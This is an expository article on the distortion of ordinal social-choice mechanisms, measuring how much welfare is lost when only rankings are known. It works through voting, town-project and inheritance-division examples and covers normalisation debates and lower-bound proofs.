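# Distortion of ordinal mechanisms: how much welfare is lost when only rankings are known

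## Rankings, utilities and the distortion ratio

Social choice theory is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into a decision, such as who wins an election, which projects a town pays for, or who gets which room in a shared house. Under most of the rules it covers, each person ranks the options from best to worst, and the rule determines a result from these rankings. A ranking doesn't show how strongly a person feels. Someone who slightly prefers a library to a park submits the same ballot as someone who would use the library daily and never visit the park. Distortion measures how much a group can lose, in the worst case, because its decision rule uses only rankings.

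There are n *agents*, the people whose preferences count (voters, in an election), and m *alternatives*, the options they choose among. A city choosing among three sites for a school might have n = 400,000 and m = 3. The distinction matters because many bounds grow with one number and do not depend on the other.

A *cardinal utility* is a number for how much an agent values an alternative. An agent with utilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for the three sites strongly prefers the first, while an agent with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has only a slight preference for it, yet both submit the same ranking. The *social welfare* of an alternative is the sum of all agents' utilities for it. Adding utilities assumes that they are comparable between people, which many economists dispute. An *ordinal mechanism* is a rule whose output depends only on the rankings, so changing agents' utilities without changing their rankings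 doesn't affect the outcome.

### Why ask for rankings

If agents reported their utilities accurately, we could maximise social welfare by adding up the utilities for each option and choosing the one with the highest total. The usual reason for not asking for utilities is the effort of reporting them. Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, cite work in behavioural economics and decision analysis showing that people find it hard to put precise numbers on options, whereas most people can say which of two options they prefer. Choices also reveal the order of people's preferences more readily than their intensity, so records of behaviour can supply rankings without a ballot. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* that agents may not even know their own utilities. Ebadian, Kahng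 and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, add that privacy can be a reason, since an agent may be willing to give a ranking but not to disclose how much is at stake.

Machines that can compute exact utilities may still have reason not to send them. In *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication*, Caragiannis and Procaccia (2010) imagine rovers on Mars choosing among a million joint plans. Each rover would need about 20 million bits to score every plan on a scale from one to a million, but only 20 bits to name its favourite.

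Advocates of range voting don't accept the case for rankings. They want voters to score each candidate on a fixed scale, a proposal that comes up again below in connection with honesty.

### Where the idea came from

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for software agents that have an exact utility for each candidate but take part in elections that use only their rankings. After discouraging first results, they assumed that utilities fall by equal steps from each rank to the next. Even then, Caragiannis and Procaccia report, the distortion of most prominent voting rules was linear in the number of alternatives. Boutilier and colleagues dropped the equal steps, kept only a mild normalisation, and turned to randomised rules. They also applied distortion to people, on the premise that voters have utilities even if they never state them. Later papers call this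 approach "implicit utilitarian voting". Boutilier and colleagues do not recommend it for every collective choice. They name applications such as recommender systems, web search and product design, where the aim is already to serve a group's total benefit.

### The definition

The agents' rankings form a ranking profile σ, and their utilities form a utility profile u. The profile u is *consistent* with σ if, whenever an agent ranks x above y, her utility for x is at least as high as her utility for y. An agent who is indifferent between two alternatives may therefore rank them in either order. Infinitely many utility profiles are consistent with any given ranking profile.

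Now take a rule f. Let OPT(u) be the highest social welfare that any alternative reaches under u, and let SW(f(σ), u) be the social welfare of what f picks. The distortion of f on the rankings σ is

dist(f, σ) = the supremum of OPT(u) / SW(f(σ), u) over all u consistent with σ.

The supremum is the largest value of the ratio or, if there is none, the limit that the ratio can approach. The distortion of the rule, dist(f), is the supremum of dist(f, σ) over all possible rankings, so it is a worst case over both the ballots and the utilities behind them. A distortion of 1 means that no welfare is lost. If every agent ranks a first, then choosing a has distortion 1 on those ballots whatever the utilities are, because no other alternative can have a higher total utility.

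The formula does not require the outcome to be a single winner. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) uses the same definition for electing a candidate and for matching agents to items.

A *deterministic* rule, such as majority vote with a fixed tie-break, returns one outcome for each set of rankings. A *randomised* rule, such as majority vote with ties settled by a coin toss, returns a lottery over outcomes, and the denominator of the ratio is then the expected social welfare. This treats agents as risk-neutral, so a half chance of something worth 1 counts as 0.5. In some applications, the probabilities instead represent shares of a budget or of time, and no chance is involved.

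Some papers report the inverse of distortion. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) uses the worst-case ratio of achieved welfare to optimal welfare, which is at most 1, with larger values being better. One of the paper's mechanisms guarantees at least 0.37·m^(−3/4) of the optimal welfare, which corresponds to a distortion of at most about 2.7·m^(3/4).

### Two alternatives, half the agents for each

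The smallest interesting case has two alternatives, a and b. Half of the n agents rank a first and the other half rank b first. Suppose each agent's utilities for a and b sum to one.

The ballots are symmetric, so they provide no basis for choosing between a and b. Suppose a deterministic rule picks a. The n/2 agents who ranked a first might value both alternatives at 1/2, while the n/2 who ranked b first value b at 1 and a at 0. Then the welfare of a is n/2 × 1/2 = n/4 and the welfare of b is n/4 + n/2 = 3n/4, so the rule loses a factor of 3. A rule that picks b does just as badly when the roles are reversed.

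A fair coin lowers the ratio to 3/2, because its expected welfare on the same utilities is the average of n/4 and 3n/4, which is n/2. No other utilities consistent with these ballots give the coin a higher ratio, since the two totals always add up to n and neither can exceed 3n/4. Biasing the coin would weaken this guarantee, because a lottery that favours a gets less than n/2 when b is the strongly preferred alternative, and vice versa. The guarantee covers only expected welfare, and half the time the coin lands on the alternative worth n/4.

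The number of agents has cancelled out of both ratios. Ten voters or ten million, the answers are 3 and 3/2.

Under majority vote, lopsided ballots are no worse than evenly split ones. If a share x of the agents, at least half, prefers the winner, the ratio is at most (2 − x)/x, which is largest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3. Lopsided ballots can be slightly worse under *random dictatorship*, which picks an agent uniformly at random and chooses that agent's favourite. If a share x prefers a, this rule chooses a with probability x. In the worst case, those agents are indifferent and the rest care only about b, so the ratio is (1 − x/2)/(x² − 3x/2 + 1). This is 1.5 at an even split and peaks at about 1.522 when x is roughly 59 per cent. In *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026) computed the same peak by optimisation and found a rule that lowers it to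 1.5: pick an agent at random, then choose her favourite with probability 0.843 and her second choice otherwise.

### Finding the worst utilities

Ebadian and colleagues proved that the worst case under unit-sum utilities can always take the form seen in the example, where the utilities were (1/2, 1/2) and (1, 0). For any rankings and any lottery, some worst case has every agent splitting her unit equally among her top r alternatives and giving the rest nothing, where r may differ from agent to agent. The proof uses the fact that every unit-sum utility function that fits a ranking is a weighted average of these equal-split patterns. The ratio can reach a number d if the welfare of the best alternative minus d times the welfare of the lottery can be at least zero. This difference is linear in each agent's utilities, so it reaches its maximum at one of the equal-split patterns, and each agent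 has only m of them to check.

An example from Shah's tutorial *Distortion in Social Choice & Beyond* (2022) shows the calculation with three voters:

- Voter 1 ranks a, then b, then c.
- Voter 2 ranks b, then a, then c.
- Voter 3 ranks a, then c, then b.

The ratio of b's welfare to a's is largest when voter 2 puts all utility on b and the other two voters are indifferent among all three alternatives. Then b has welfare 1/3 + 1 + 1/3 and a has 1/3 + 0 + 1/3, a ratio of 5/2. Alternative c can never have higher welfare than a, because all three voters rank it lower, so the distortion of choosing a is 5/2. Choosing b has distortion 7, because voters 1 and 3 might value only a while voter 2 is indifferent, and a then has welfare 7/3 while b has 1/3. Choosing c has infinite distortion, since nobody ranks it first and its welfare could be zero. The best deterministic choice for these ballots is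 therefore a.

### Scaling the utilities

How bad the worst case gets depends heavily on which utilities count as possible. Three assumptions recur.

- *Unrestricted* utilities are any non-negative numbers that fit the rankings. One agent may value her favourite at 2 and another at 2 million.
- *Unit-sum* utilities add up to 1 for each agent, as in 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.
- *Unit-range* utilities run from 0 for an agent's least preferred alternative to 1 for her favourite, as in 1, 0.4 and 0.

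The ballots from the two-alternative example, half for a and half for b, give three different answers:

| Utilities | Deterministic rule | Fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | no limit | 2 |
| Unit-sum | 3 | 3/2 |
| Unit-range | 1 | 1 |

In the unrestricted row, a single supporter of b can value it arbitrarily highly, so a rule that picks a may achieve only a tiny fraction of the best possible welfare. The coin still achieves at least half of the larger total on average, which gives the distortion of 2. In the unit-range row, majority vote is optimal, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen observe, because with two alternatives every agent has utility 1 for one and 0 for the other, so counting votes is the same as adding utilities. At m = 3, rankings no longer determine utilities, because the middle alternative can be worth anything from 0 to 1.

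Both normalisations need justifying. Boutilier and colleagues defend unit-sum on the grounds that it gives agents equal weight. Without it, an agent with utility 1 for her favourite and 0 for everything else would have twice as much influence on which alternative counts as best as an agent with 1/2 for hers and 0 for everything else. The argument for unit-range starts from the theory of choice under risk, in which an agent's utilities are meaningful only up to stretching and shifting, so a convention has to fix the two ends of the scale. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen concede that adding the normalised utilities together is arguably ad hoc. The ratio also depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every utility in the two-alternative example would change n/4 against 3n/4 into 5n/4 against 7n/4, reducing the ratio from 3 to 1.4 without changing anyone's preferences.

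Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, collects seven reasons for normalising utilities. One, which he calls somewhat "self-serving", is that there is little hope of a reasonable bound without normalisation. His own addition is more interesting because its conclusion does not depend on the scale. Suppose a rule has distortion at most d under unit-sum utilities. Then no other outcome can give every agent at least d times her utility from the chosen outcome and some agent more than d times, because its total utility would then exceed d times the chosen outcome's total. This conclusion holds however each agent's utilities are rescaled, because it only compares her utilities with each other.

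A separate branch of the literature replaces utilities with costs, measured as distances between agents and alternatives in an unknown space.

### Honest ballots

The discussion so far assumes that agents report their true rankings. A mechanism is *truthful* if no agent can gain by misreporting her preferences, where gains under a randomised mechanism are measured in expected utility. Random dictatorship is truthful because an agent's ballot matters only if she is drawn, and then her best report is her real favourite. Plurality, which elects the alternative with the most first places, is not truthful. Suppose a and b have five votes each, c has one, and ties go to a. If c's only supporter prefers b to a, she does better to vote for b, who then wins six to five.

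Range voting would maximise social welfare exactly if everyone scored candidates honestly, but it is not truthful, since a voter can gain by exaggerating. Asking only for rankings prevents exaggerated scores, but voters may still gain by misreporting their order of preference. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that when there are three or more alternatives and each of them can win, the only truthful deterministic mechanisms are dictatorships, in which one fixed agent's favourite always wins. Randomisation allows many more truthful mechanisms, which is a second reason, besides the better ratios, why so much of the work on distortion concerns lotteries.

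### Growth rates

Exact values like 3 or 1.522 are rare. Most theorems describe how distortion grows as n or m gets large, ignoring constant factors, in a standard notation:

- O(n) means growth at most proportional to n. A rule whose distortion never exceeds 5n + 7 has distortion O(n).
- Ω(n) means growth at least proportional to n. If every rule has distortion n/4 or more on some set of ballots, the best possible distortion is Ω(n).
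- Θ(n) means both at once. A distortion that always lies between n/4 and 5n + 7 is Θ(n).

For elections with unit-sum utilities, *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives the best achievable distortion as Θ(m²) for deterministic rules and Θ(√m) for randomised ones, where m is the number of candidates. Both guarantees get worse as the number of candidates grows, but neither depends on the number of voters, n.

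Constant factors can still determine which rule to use when m is small. Ebadian and colleagues computed the distortion of randomised rules that award points by rank and choose each alternative with probability proportional to its points. With five alternatives, the rule with the best growth rate had a distortion of 3.173, while another with a worse growth rate had a lower distortion of 2.682.

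## One common choice: a strong preference hidden among n agents

A town with 100 residents can pay for one of 100 projects, and each resident has a different favourite. One resident would get a utility of 1,000 from her favourite and nothing from any other project. Each of the other 99 would get 0.01 from their favourite and nothing from the rest. The first resident's project is the best choice, with a total utility of 1,000 against 0.01 for any other.

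An ordinal mechanism uses only the 100 rankings, so it can't tell which resident has the strong preference. Suppose it picks each project with equal probability. Its expected welfare is 1/100 × 1,000 + 99/100 × 0.01, or about 10.01, which is roughly a hundredth of the best possible welfare. If the other 99 residents gain nothing, the best possible welfare is exactly 100 times the expected welfare.

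No rule that uses only rankings can guarantee more than that hundredth. When utilities are unrestricted, the lowest distortion a randomised rule can guarantee is exactly min(n, m), where n is the number of agents and m is the number of alternatives. With at least two agents and two alternatives, every deterministic rule has unbounded distortion.

### Why no lottery can do better

Let k = min(n, m), and consider any rankings in which k different alternatives are each ranked first by at least one agent. The lower positions can be filled in any way. In the town, k is 100 and every resident has a different favourite. With 400,000 voters and three school sites, k is 3 and each site is ranked first by at least one voter.

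The rule turns these rankings into a lottery. The probabilities of the k favourites add up to at most 1, so at least one favourite, x, has a probability of at most 1/k. Suppose one agent who ranks x first values it at 1,000 and everything else at 0, and all the other agents value everything at 0. These utilities fit the rankings, because an indifferent agent may rank the alternatives in any order. The best possible welfare is then 1,000 and the lottery's expected welfare is at most 1,000/k, so the ratio is at least k.

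Setting some utilities to zero simplifies the argument but doesn't affect the supremum. Replacing the zeros with tiny positive utilities in the right order gives a ratio below k but as close to it as one likes. Boutilier and colleagues use this argument for ballots on which every alternative is some agent's favourite, which requires at least as many agents as alternatives, and get a bound proportional to m. With fewer agents than alternatives, the probability can be spread over only n favourites, and the bound is n.

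A deterministic rule puts all its probability on one alternative. If two agents have different favourites, at least one favourite has probability 0, and its supporter may hold all the utility. This can happen even with a large majority. If 99 agents rank a first and one ranks b first, a rule that picks a could provide no welfare, because all the utility may be the one agent's utility for b. Picking b has the same problem if all the utility is the 99 agents' utility for a. The loss has a finite bound only when every agent has the same favourite.

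Many voters can share the strong preference. Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023), in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting*, describe 100 voters who split evenly between a and b. The supporters of a value it at 1 and b at 0, while the supporters of b value it at 100 and a at 0. If a wins, the total value to voters is 50 instead of 5,000, and the ratio grows without limit as the supporters of a care less about it. Flanigan and colleagues consider only deterministic rules because of the political hurdles to choosing by lottery. Public elections seldom use lotteries except to break ties, so the infinite bound is the relevant one for them.

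### Lotteries that reach the bound

A factor of m is easy to guarantee by drawing an alternative uniformly at random, without looking at the ballots. The best alternative is drawn with probability 1/m, so the expected welfare is at least 1/m of the optimum.

Random dictatorship guarantees a factor of n. Let o be the best alternative and let tᵢ be the favourite of agent i. Each agent is drawn with probability 1/n, so the expected welfare is

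(1/n) · Σᵢ SW(tᵢ) ≥ (1/n) · Σᵢ uᵢ(tᵢ) ≥ (1/n) · Σᵢ uᵢ(o) = OPT/n.

The first inequality holds because we count only what each drawn agent gets from her own favourite, not what the others get from it. The second holds because no agent values o more than her favourite.

A designer knows n and m before anyone votes, so they can use random dictatorship when n < m and the uniform draw otherwise. The distortion is then at most min(n, m), which matches the lower bound. Both rules are truthful, so requiring truthfulness does not increase the best achievable distortion here.

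Each of the two rules can do badly where the other does well. With 99 agents for a and one for b, random dictatorship picks b only one time in 100 and may lose a factor of 100 of welfare, whereas a fair coin never loses more than a factor of 2. If all 100 residents of the town had the same favourite, random dictatorship would always pick it, while the uniform draw would pick it one time in 100.

One rule covers both cases. It lists every alternative that at least one agent ranks first and picks one uniformly at random. If the list has k alternatives, the expected welfare is at least 1/k of the sum of the agents' utilities for their favourites, and no alternative's welfare can exceed that sum. The distortion on those ballots is therefore at most k, and by the lower-bound argument no lottery can guarantee less. The rule isn't truthful, though. Suppose an agent values a at 1, b at 0.9 and c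 at 0, and the other agents' first choices are a and c. Ranking a first gives her an expected utility of 0.5, while ranking b first adds b to the list and raises it to about 0.63.

The averaging step also explains why n can take the place of m. Ebadian and Shah (2025), in *Every Bit Helps*, use it for a deterministic rule that asks each agent for her utility for her favourite candidate, then elects the candidate with the largest reported total. At most n candidates can be somebody's favourite, so the average runs over at most min(n, m) candidates and the distortion is at most min(n, m). They remark that almost all papers on distortion in voting give bounds in m alone. Such bounds are reasonable for an election with more voters than candidates, but useless when each alternative is a whole plan. For example, ten people can take ten rooms in 3,628,800 ways. If each way counts as an alternative,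 a bound of m is 3,628,800, while a bound of n is 10.

Ebadian and Shah also write that, without restrictions on utilities, all ordinal voting rules have unbounded distortion. This is right for deterministic rules. For lotteries it holds only in the sense that min(n, m) can be arbitrarily large, since the bound is finite for any given numbers of agents and alternatives.

### Why the loss grows with n

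The town example can be varied to give 100 cases, with a different resident gaining 1,000 in each and everyone else gaining nothing. Each resident's ranking is the same in all 100 cases, so any rule must use the same lottery in each. The share of the optimum that it recovers in a given case is the probability that the lottery picks the favourite of the resident who gains. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so no rule recovers more than 1 per cent on average across the 100 cases. A deterministic rule can recover everything in one case and nothing in the other 99, while the uniform lottery recovers 1 per cent in every case.

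If each of the n residents is equally likely to be the one who cares, no rule can achieve an average share above 1/n, so the result doesn't depend on one unlucky input. Each added resident with a new favourite is one more person who might have the strong preference, and the ballots still don't reveal who does. With 200 residents and 200 favourites, the share falls to half a per cent, although the best project is still worth 1,000.

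The loss shrinks quickly when more people care. If ten of the 100 residents each gain 1,000 from their own favourites, the lottery's expected welfare is 100 and the ratio is 10. If all 100 residents gain that much, every project is equally good and the ratio is 1. The ratio is therefore near n only if nearly all the possible gains belong to one agent, at least when nobody gains from anyone else's favourite.

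Random dictatorship can also lose a factor near n when there is no inequality between agents. Suppose there is also a 101st project, a park, which every resident ranks second. Each resident values her own favourite at 1,000 and the park at 999. The park is worth 99,900 in total, but random dictatorship always picks a project worth 1,000 instead. A sensible committee would use the fact that everyone ranks the park near the top, but a rule that minimises worst-case distortion under unrestricted utilities can't. If it gave the park half the probability and split the rest equally among the 100 favourites, the ratio here would drop to about 2. But in the case of the lone resident who gains 1,000, the ratio would rise from 100 to 200, because her project would be picked only one time in 200.

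So under the worst-case criterion, the best lottery ignores both a unanimous second choice and the number of people who support each first choice. When every alternative is somebody's favourite, the best lottery is the uniform one. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) states this for elections with many voters. Ebadian and colleagues, in their paper on proportional fairness, call the unrestricted case degenerate and conclude that rankings then carry no significant information about total welfare. Choosing the winner uniformly at random, regardless of the ballots, is hard to take seriously as practical advice. The bound is better read as a measure of how much depends on assumptions about the utilities.

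### Whether one agent can care a thousand times more

The standard objection is that the example makes no sense because it measures one resident's gain of 1,000 and another's of 0.01 on a single scale. Lionel Robbins argued in his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, from the 1930s, that no observation could show one person's satisfaction to be greater than another's, so such comparisons are value judgements, not findings. Kenneth Arrow took a similar view in 1951 and built his theory of social choice on rankings alone.

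The theory of choice under risk strengthens this point, because it determines each person's utilities only up to multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant. If a resident gains 0.01 from a bandstand, multiplying all her utilities by ten million leaves her choices unchanged, including those between gambles. But her gain from the bandstand becomes 100,000, which makes it the town's best project. Boutilier and colleagues concede that the theory gives little support to comparing utilities between people, and that many voting rules make no sense as attempts to maximise a sum of utilities.

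Replacing the uniform lottery with the first resident's project would not benefit everyone. It raises her expected utility from 10 to 1,000, but each of the other 99 residents loses a 1 per cent chance of getting their favourite. The claim that the town loses 99 per cent of its possible welfare therefore depends entirely on weighing her gain against their losses. Someone who rejects such weighing can accept the algebra and still hold that the ratio of 100 measures nothing.

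John Harsanyi gave the best-known defence of adding utilities. In 1955 he assumed that each person's preferences over gambles, and society's, obey the axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every person is. Then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities. He also offered a thought experiment in which an observer has an equal chance of being any member of the group. In the town, she would prefer the first resident's project to the bandstand, because it would give her one chance in 100 of gaining 1,000.

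This supports the sum but doesn't supply the weights. To set them, the observer has to compare being the first resident with her project to being the other with a bandstand, which is the comparison in dispute. *Fair Utilitarianism* recounts a related objection by Amartya Sen and John Weymark that the theorem concerns the utilities that describe choices between gambles, and that identifying these with how well people's lives go takes a separate argument. Several more recent writers, including Matthew Adler and Hilary Greaves, have defended the identification. Even if they are right, a designer who accepts Harsanyi's weighted sum but doesn't know the weights has the same problem as one who faces unrestricted utilities, because multiplying an agent's weight by 1,000 has the same effect as multiplying her utilities by 1,000. The bound of min(n, m) therefore applies to that designer.

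Agents' utilities are easy to compare when the options have effects in a common unit. If a clinic can stock only one of 100 drugs, and a patient's utility is the increase in her chance of survival, then the sum of utilities is the expected number of extra survivors, and one patient may have far more to gain than another. Firms choosing a shared technical standard can measure their gains in profit. Boutilier and colleagues argue that utilities are at least roughly comparable in much of computational economics and electronic commerce, where designers routinely treat agents as having numerical valuations and try to maximise the total. Money is a less reliable unit for comparing individuals than firms, since a rich person may pay more for a small benefit than a poor person can pay for a large one.

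The case for comparing utilities thus looks strongest where there is something to measure. In those settings it may also be feasible to ask agents for a few numbers as well as rankings. Even one *value query* per agent, which asks for her exact utility for one option, changes the bounds. The harder cases arise when people plainly differ in how much they stand to gain or lose but nobody has a unit for it.

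### What normalising assumes away

Most work on distortion in elections avoids the problem by putting all agents' utilities on the same scale. The idea is older than the distortion literature. *Fair Utilitarianism* notes that Arrow, in 1951, credited the philosopher Abraham Kaplan with the idea of utilities that run from 0 to 1, apparently on the basis of a conversation. Economists later studied the rule that maximises the sum of such utilities, calling it "relative utilitarianism".

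In the town, normalising removes the loss completely. When each resident's utilities are scaled to add up to 1, her favourite project is worth 1 to her and every other project is worth 0. All 100 projects then have a welfare of 1, so the uniform lottery is as good as any other choice. Normalising changes how the outcome is judged, but not the mechanism or the ballots.

Whether the new standard is better depends on its purpose. Aziz also suggests that normalised utilities reflect a concern with how much of her best possible outcome each agent gets, rather than with absolute amounts. On that view, the resident who gains 1,000 and the one who gains 0.01 have equal claims, because each gets everything or nothing. He also mentions that a common scale stops agents from winning by reporting enormous numbers, but this matters little for an ordinal mechanism, where nobody reports numbers. The argument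 from equal influence is stronger, at least for elections, because a democracy doesn't normally give extra votes to people who care more.

But normalising utilities to give voters equal influence over a decision also treats them as having equal stakes in it. Flanigan and colleagues point out that the unit-sum assumption rules out voters whom the decision affects to very different degrees, while real elections may well include a minority with far more at stake than the majority that outvotes it. In their example, the 50 supporters of b have utilities of 100 and the 50 supporters of a have utilities of 1. After normalisation, each side has a total of 50 and the election is a tie. If b is a flood barrier and its supporters live by the river, the tie is an artefact of the scale. Low distortion under unit-sum utilities therefore does not guarantee that the rule protects such a minority.

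Normalised utilities also depend on which options are on the list. Ge and colleagues observe that adding a duplicate of an existing option changes which unit-sum utilities are compatible with the rankings. Suppose 60 residents care only about getting a library and 40 care only about a swimming pool, so the library has a welfare of 60 and the pool 40. If an architect then submits a second library design that the library's supporters like just as much, each of them must split her unit between the two designs. Each design now has a welfare of 30, so the pool becomes the best choice even though nobody has changed her mind about libraries or pools.

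Ge and colleagues avoid this by normalising feature weights and scores instead. In their model, every option has a score on each of d features, every agent has a weight for each feature, and her utility for an option is the weighted sum of its scores. Each agent's weights add up to 1, and so do each option's scores. Duplicates then make no difference, and the bounds depend on d instead of m. Both normalisations are needed, because if an option's scores can be arbitrarily large, one agent may gain enormously from an option that the other n − 1 rank lower, and the distortion is again unbounded.

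Flanigan and colleagues leave the utilities unrestricted but assume that each voter ranks the alternatives by a mixture of her own utility and everyone's average utility, with weight γ on the average. In the town, γ = 0.01 is enough to make all 100 residents rank the first resident's project first. Her project brings an average of 10 per person, which counts for 0.1 with each of the others, while their own favourites count for only about 0.0099. More generally, suppose every voter gives at least some minimum positive weight to the average. Then the distortion of Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative that wins the most head-to-head majority contests, is bounded by a constant that depends on that minimum weight but not on the number of alternatives. If up to half of the voters are entirely selfish, the bound grows only by a further constant factor.

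This assumption is more attractive than equal stakes for a village meeting where people know who lives by the river, and Flanigan and colleagues cite evidence that public deliberation makes participants more public-spirited. It is demanding elsewhere, because voters have to estimate how much strangers stand to gain and compare that with their own gains. The comparison between people that Robbins objected to therefore remains, but each voter makes it instead of the designer.

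When many voters make a single common choice, assuming unit-sum utilities (each voter's utilities add up to 1) improves the distortion bounds from m to order √m for lotteries and from infinity to order m² for deterministic rules. Normalising helps less when agents divide goods among themselves, where the best possible distortion is n even with this normalisation.

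## Dividing goods: complete rankings do no better than no information

Two sisters inherit 100 household items, and an executor has to divide them. The items are *indivisible goods*, meaning that each one goes whole to one sister. Values are *additive*, so a sister values a pile at the sum of her values for the items in it. They are also *unit-sum*, so each sister's values for the 100 items add up to 1. The social welfare of a division is the sum of each sister's value for her own pile.

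The executor could give the whole house to the elder sister without asking anyone anything. The welfare is then exactly 1, and no division can be worth more than 2, so he loses at most a factor of 2. He could also ask both sisters to rank all 100 items, but Halpern and Shah (2021) proved in *Fair and Efficient Resource Allocation with Partial Information* that this can't improve his guarantee. When n agents with additive, unit-sum utilities divide goods, the best distortion of any ordinal rule is exactly n, even if the rule uses complete rankings and lotteries. This distortion is the worst case over the number of goods as well as over rankings and utilities. Giving everything to one agent already achieves n, because the welfare is then 1 and the optimum is at most n.

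### Two sisters with the same ranking

Suppose both sisters rank the items in the same order, from item 1 to item 100. One sister values the first ten items at 1/10 each and the rest at 0. The other values all 100 items at 1/100 each. Both sets of values fit the ranking, since tied items can be ranked in any order. The best division gives the first ten items to the sister who values only those and the remaining 90 to the other, for a total welfare of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

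The executor has two identical ballots and cannot tell which sister is which. If he tosses a coin for the whole house, each sister expects half of her total value, and the expected welfare is 1. Tossing a separate coin for every item gives the same expected welfare.

A cleverer split doesn't help. Suppose he gives the first ten items to the elder sister and the rest to the younger. If the elder is the one who wants only those ten, the welfare is 1.9. If the younger is the one who wants only those ten, the elder values her items at 0.1 in total, the younger gets 90 items she doesn't want, and the welfare is 0.1. The average over the two cases is 1, and the same is true of every division. Each of the first ten items is worth 1/10 to whoever gets it in one case and 1/100 in the other, while each of the remaining 90 is worth 0 in one case and 1/100 in the other. Over all items and both cases,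 these values add up to 2. No lottery can therefore have an expected welfare above 1 in both cases, so every rule loses a factor of at least 1.9 in one of them.

The ratio approaches 2 as the list gets longer. If there are x² items and one sister wants only the first x, the optimum is 2 − 1/x and no rule can guarantee more than 1, so the ratio is 1.99 with 10,000 items and 1.999 with a million. The ratio can also be high for short lists. If one sister wants only the first item and the other values all the items equally, it is 1.5 with two items and 1.9 with ten.

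Now suppose three heirs rank 1,000 items in the same order. One values only the first 10, another only the first 100, and another all 1,000, and each heir splits their value equally among those items. The best division gives the first 10 items to the first heir, the next 90 to the second and the last 900 to the third, for a welfare of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.8. The rankings fit all six ways of assigning these values to the heirs. Any division has an average welfare of 1 across the six, so its welfare is at most 1 in at least one of them, and the ratio is at least 2.8.

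### The proof for n agents

Halpern and Shah's proof follows the same pattern. Let x be an integer and ε = 1/x. There are xⁿ goods, and every agent ranks good 1 first, good 2 second and so on. An agent of type ℓ values each of the first x^ℓ goods at 1/x^ℓ and all later goods at 0. There is exactly one agent of each type from 1 to n, but the ballots are identical, so they can't be used to work out which agent has which type.

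We divide the goods into blocks, where W₁ contains goods 1 to x and, for ℓ ≥ 2, W_ℓ contains goods x^(ℓ−1) + 1 to x^ℓ. At least a 1 − ε share of the goods that a type-ℓ agent wants is in W_ℓ, so giving each block to the agent of the matching type yields a welfare of at least (1 − ε)n.

For any rule, let X(i, ℓ) be agent i's expected share of block W_ℓ. These shares form an n × n matrix, and each column adds up to 1 because the rule gives out the whole block. The lottery affects agents' expected utilities only through these shares, since no agent cares which goods she gets from within a block. If agent i has type ℓ, she gets at most X(i, ℓ) from W_ℓ and at most ε from everything else, so her expected utility is at most X(i, ℓ) + ε.

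The last step assigns the types to the agents at random, with every assignment equally likely. Each agent then has each type with probability 1/n. The expected sum of the n matrix entries that match agents to their types is

(1/n) · Σᵢ Σ_ℓ X(i, ℓ) = (1/n) · n = 1.

Some assignment must have a sum no higher than this average. Under that assignment the rule's expected welfare is at most 1 + nε, while the optimum is at least (1 − ε)n. Hence

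distortion ≥ (1 − ε)n / (1 + nε),

which approaches n as x grows and ε shrinks to zero.

For n = 2 and x = 10, the formula gives 1.5 rather than the 1.9 of the sisters' case, because the proof counts an extra ε for each agent, which she may not get. The average welfare over the assignments is exactly 1, because each type's values add up to 1 and the rule gives out all the goods. With this average, the ratio is at least 1 + (n − 1)(1 − ε), which is 1.9 for two agents and 2.8 for three.

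The construction needs a very large number of goods when n is large. With ten agents and x = 10, it has ten billion goods and a ratio of 9.1. Another example could use fewer goods, but there is a limit to how few. The good in j-th place on an agent's ranking is worth at most 1/j to her, because the j − 1 goods above it are worth at least as much and the total is 1. When everyone has the same ranking, the best welfare is therefore at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. For 100 goods this sum is about 5.2, so ten agents who rank 100 goods identically lose a factor of at most 5.2 when one of them takes everything. The sum first reaches 9 at 4,550 goods. The theorem therefore applies to divisions of ordinary size when there are two or three agents, but for ten agents with identical rankings it is close to the truth only when there are thousands of goods.

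The bound of n comes from ballots on which everybody ranks the items in the same order. When agents disagree, rankings can be very useful. Suppose the two sisters rank the 100 items in exactly opposite orders and each gets her top 50. Each then has at least half of her total value of 1, so the welfare is at least 1. The best division can differ only by moving the dividing line in favour of one sister, who gains at most another 1/2. Its welfare is therefore at most 1.5 times as high, whatever the sisters' values.

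### Equal totals, different concentration

Normalising utilities removed the loss in the town example, where one resident had a much larger stake in a common choice than everyone else. It doesn't help with the sisters, who each already have a total value of 1, because the executor doesn't know how that value is distributed across the items. The sister who wants only ten items loses everything if she misses them, whereas her sibling could give them up and keep 90 per cent of her value. A good division lets the agents with concentrated values choose from the top of the list and gives the others more items to compensate. Unit-sum utilities fix each agent's total value, but neither they nor a ranking limit how concentrated that value is.

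The best lottery has a distortion of n with or without the normalisation. Even if utilities are unrestricted, giving everything to an agent drawn at random achieves this. The expected welfare is the average of the agents' total values, and the optimum can't exceed the sum of those totals, so the ratio is at most n. The sisters' example and its larger versions show that no lottery does better even when all totals are equal. Normalising helps only deterministic rules, whose distortion is otherwise unbounded for the same reason as in a common choice. When utilities are normalised, these rules can match the best lottery.

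### Requiring the division to be fair

An executor who gives the whole house to one sister achieves the best possible worst-case welfare, but the other sister is unlikely to consider this fair. Halpern and Shah therefore also studied rules that must always produce a fair outcome, whatever values lie behind the rankings.

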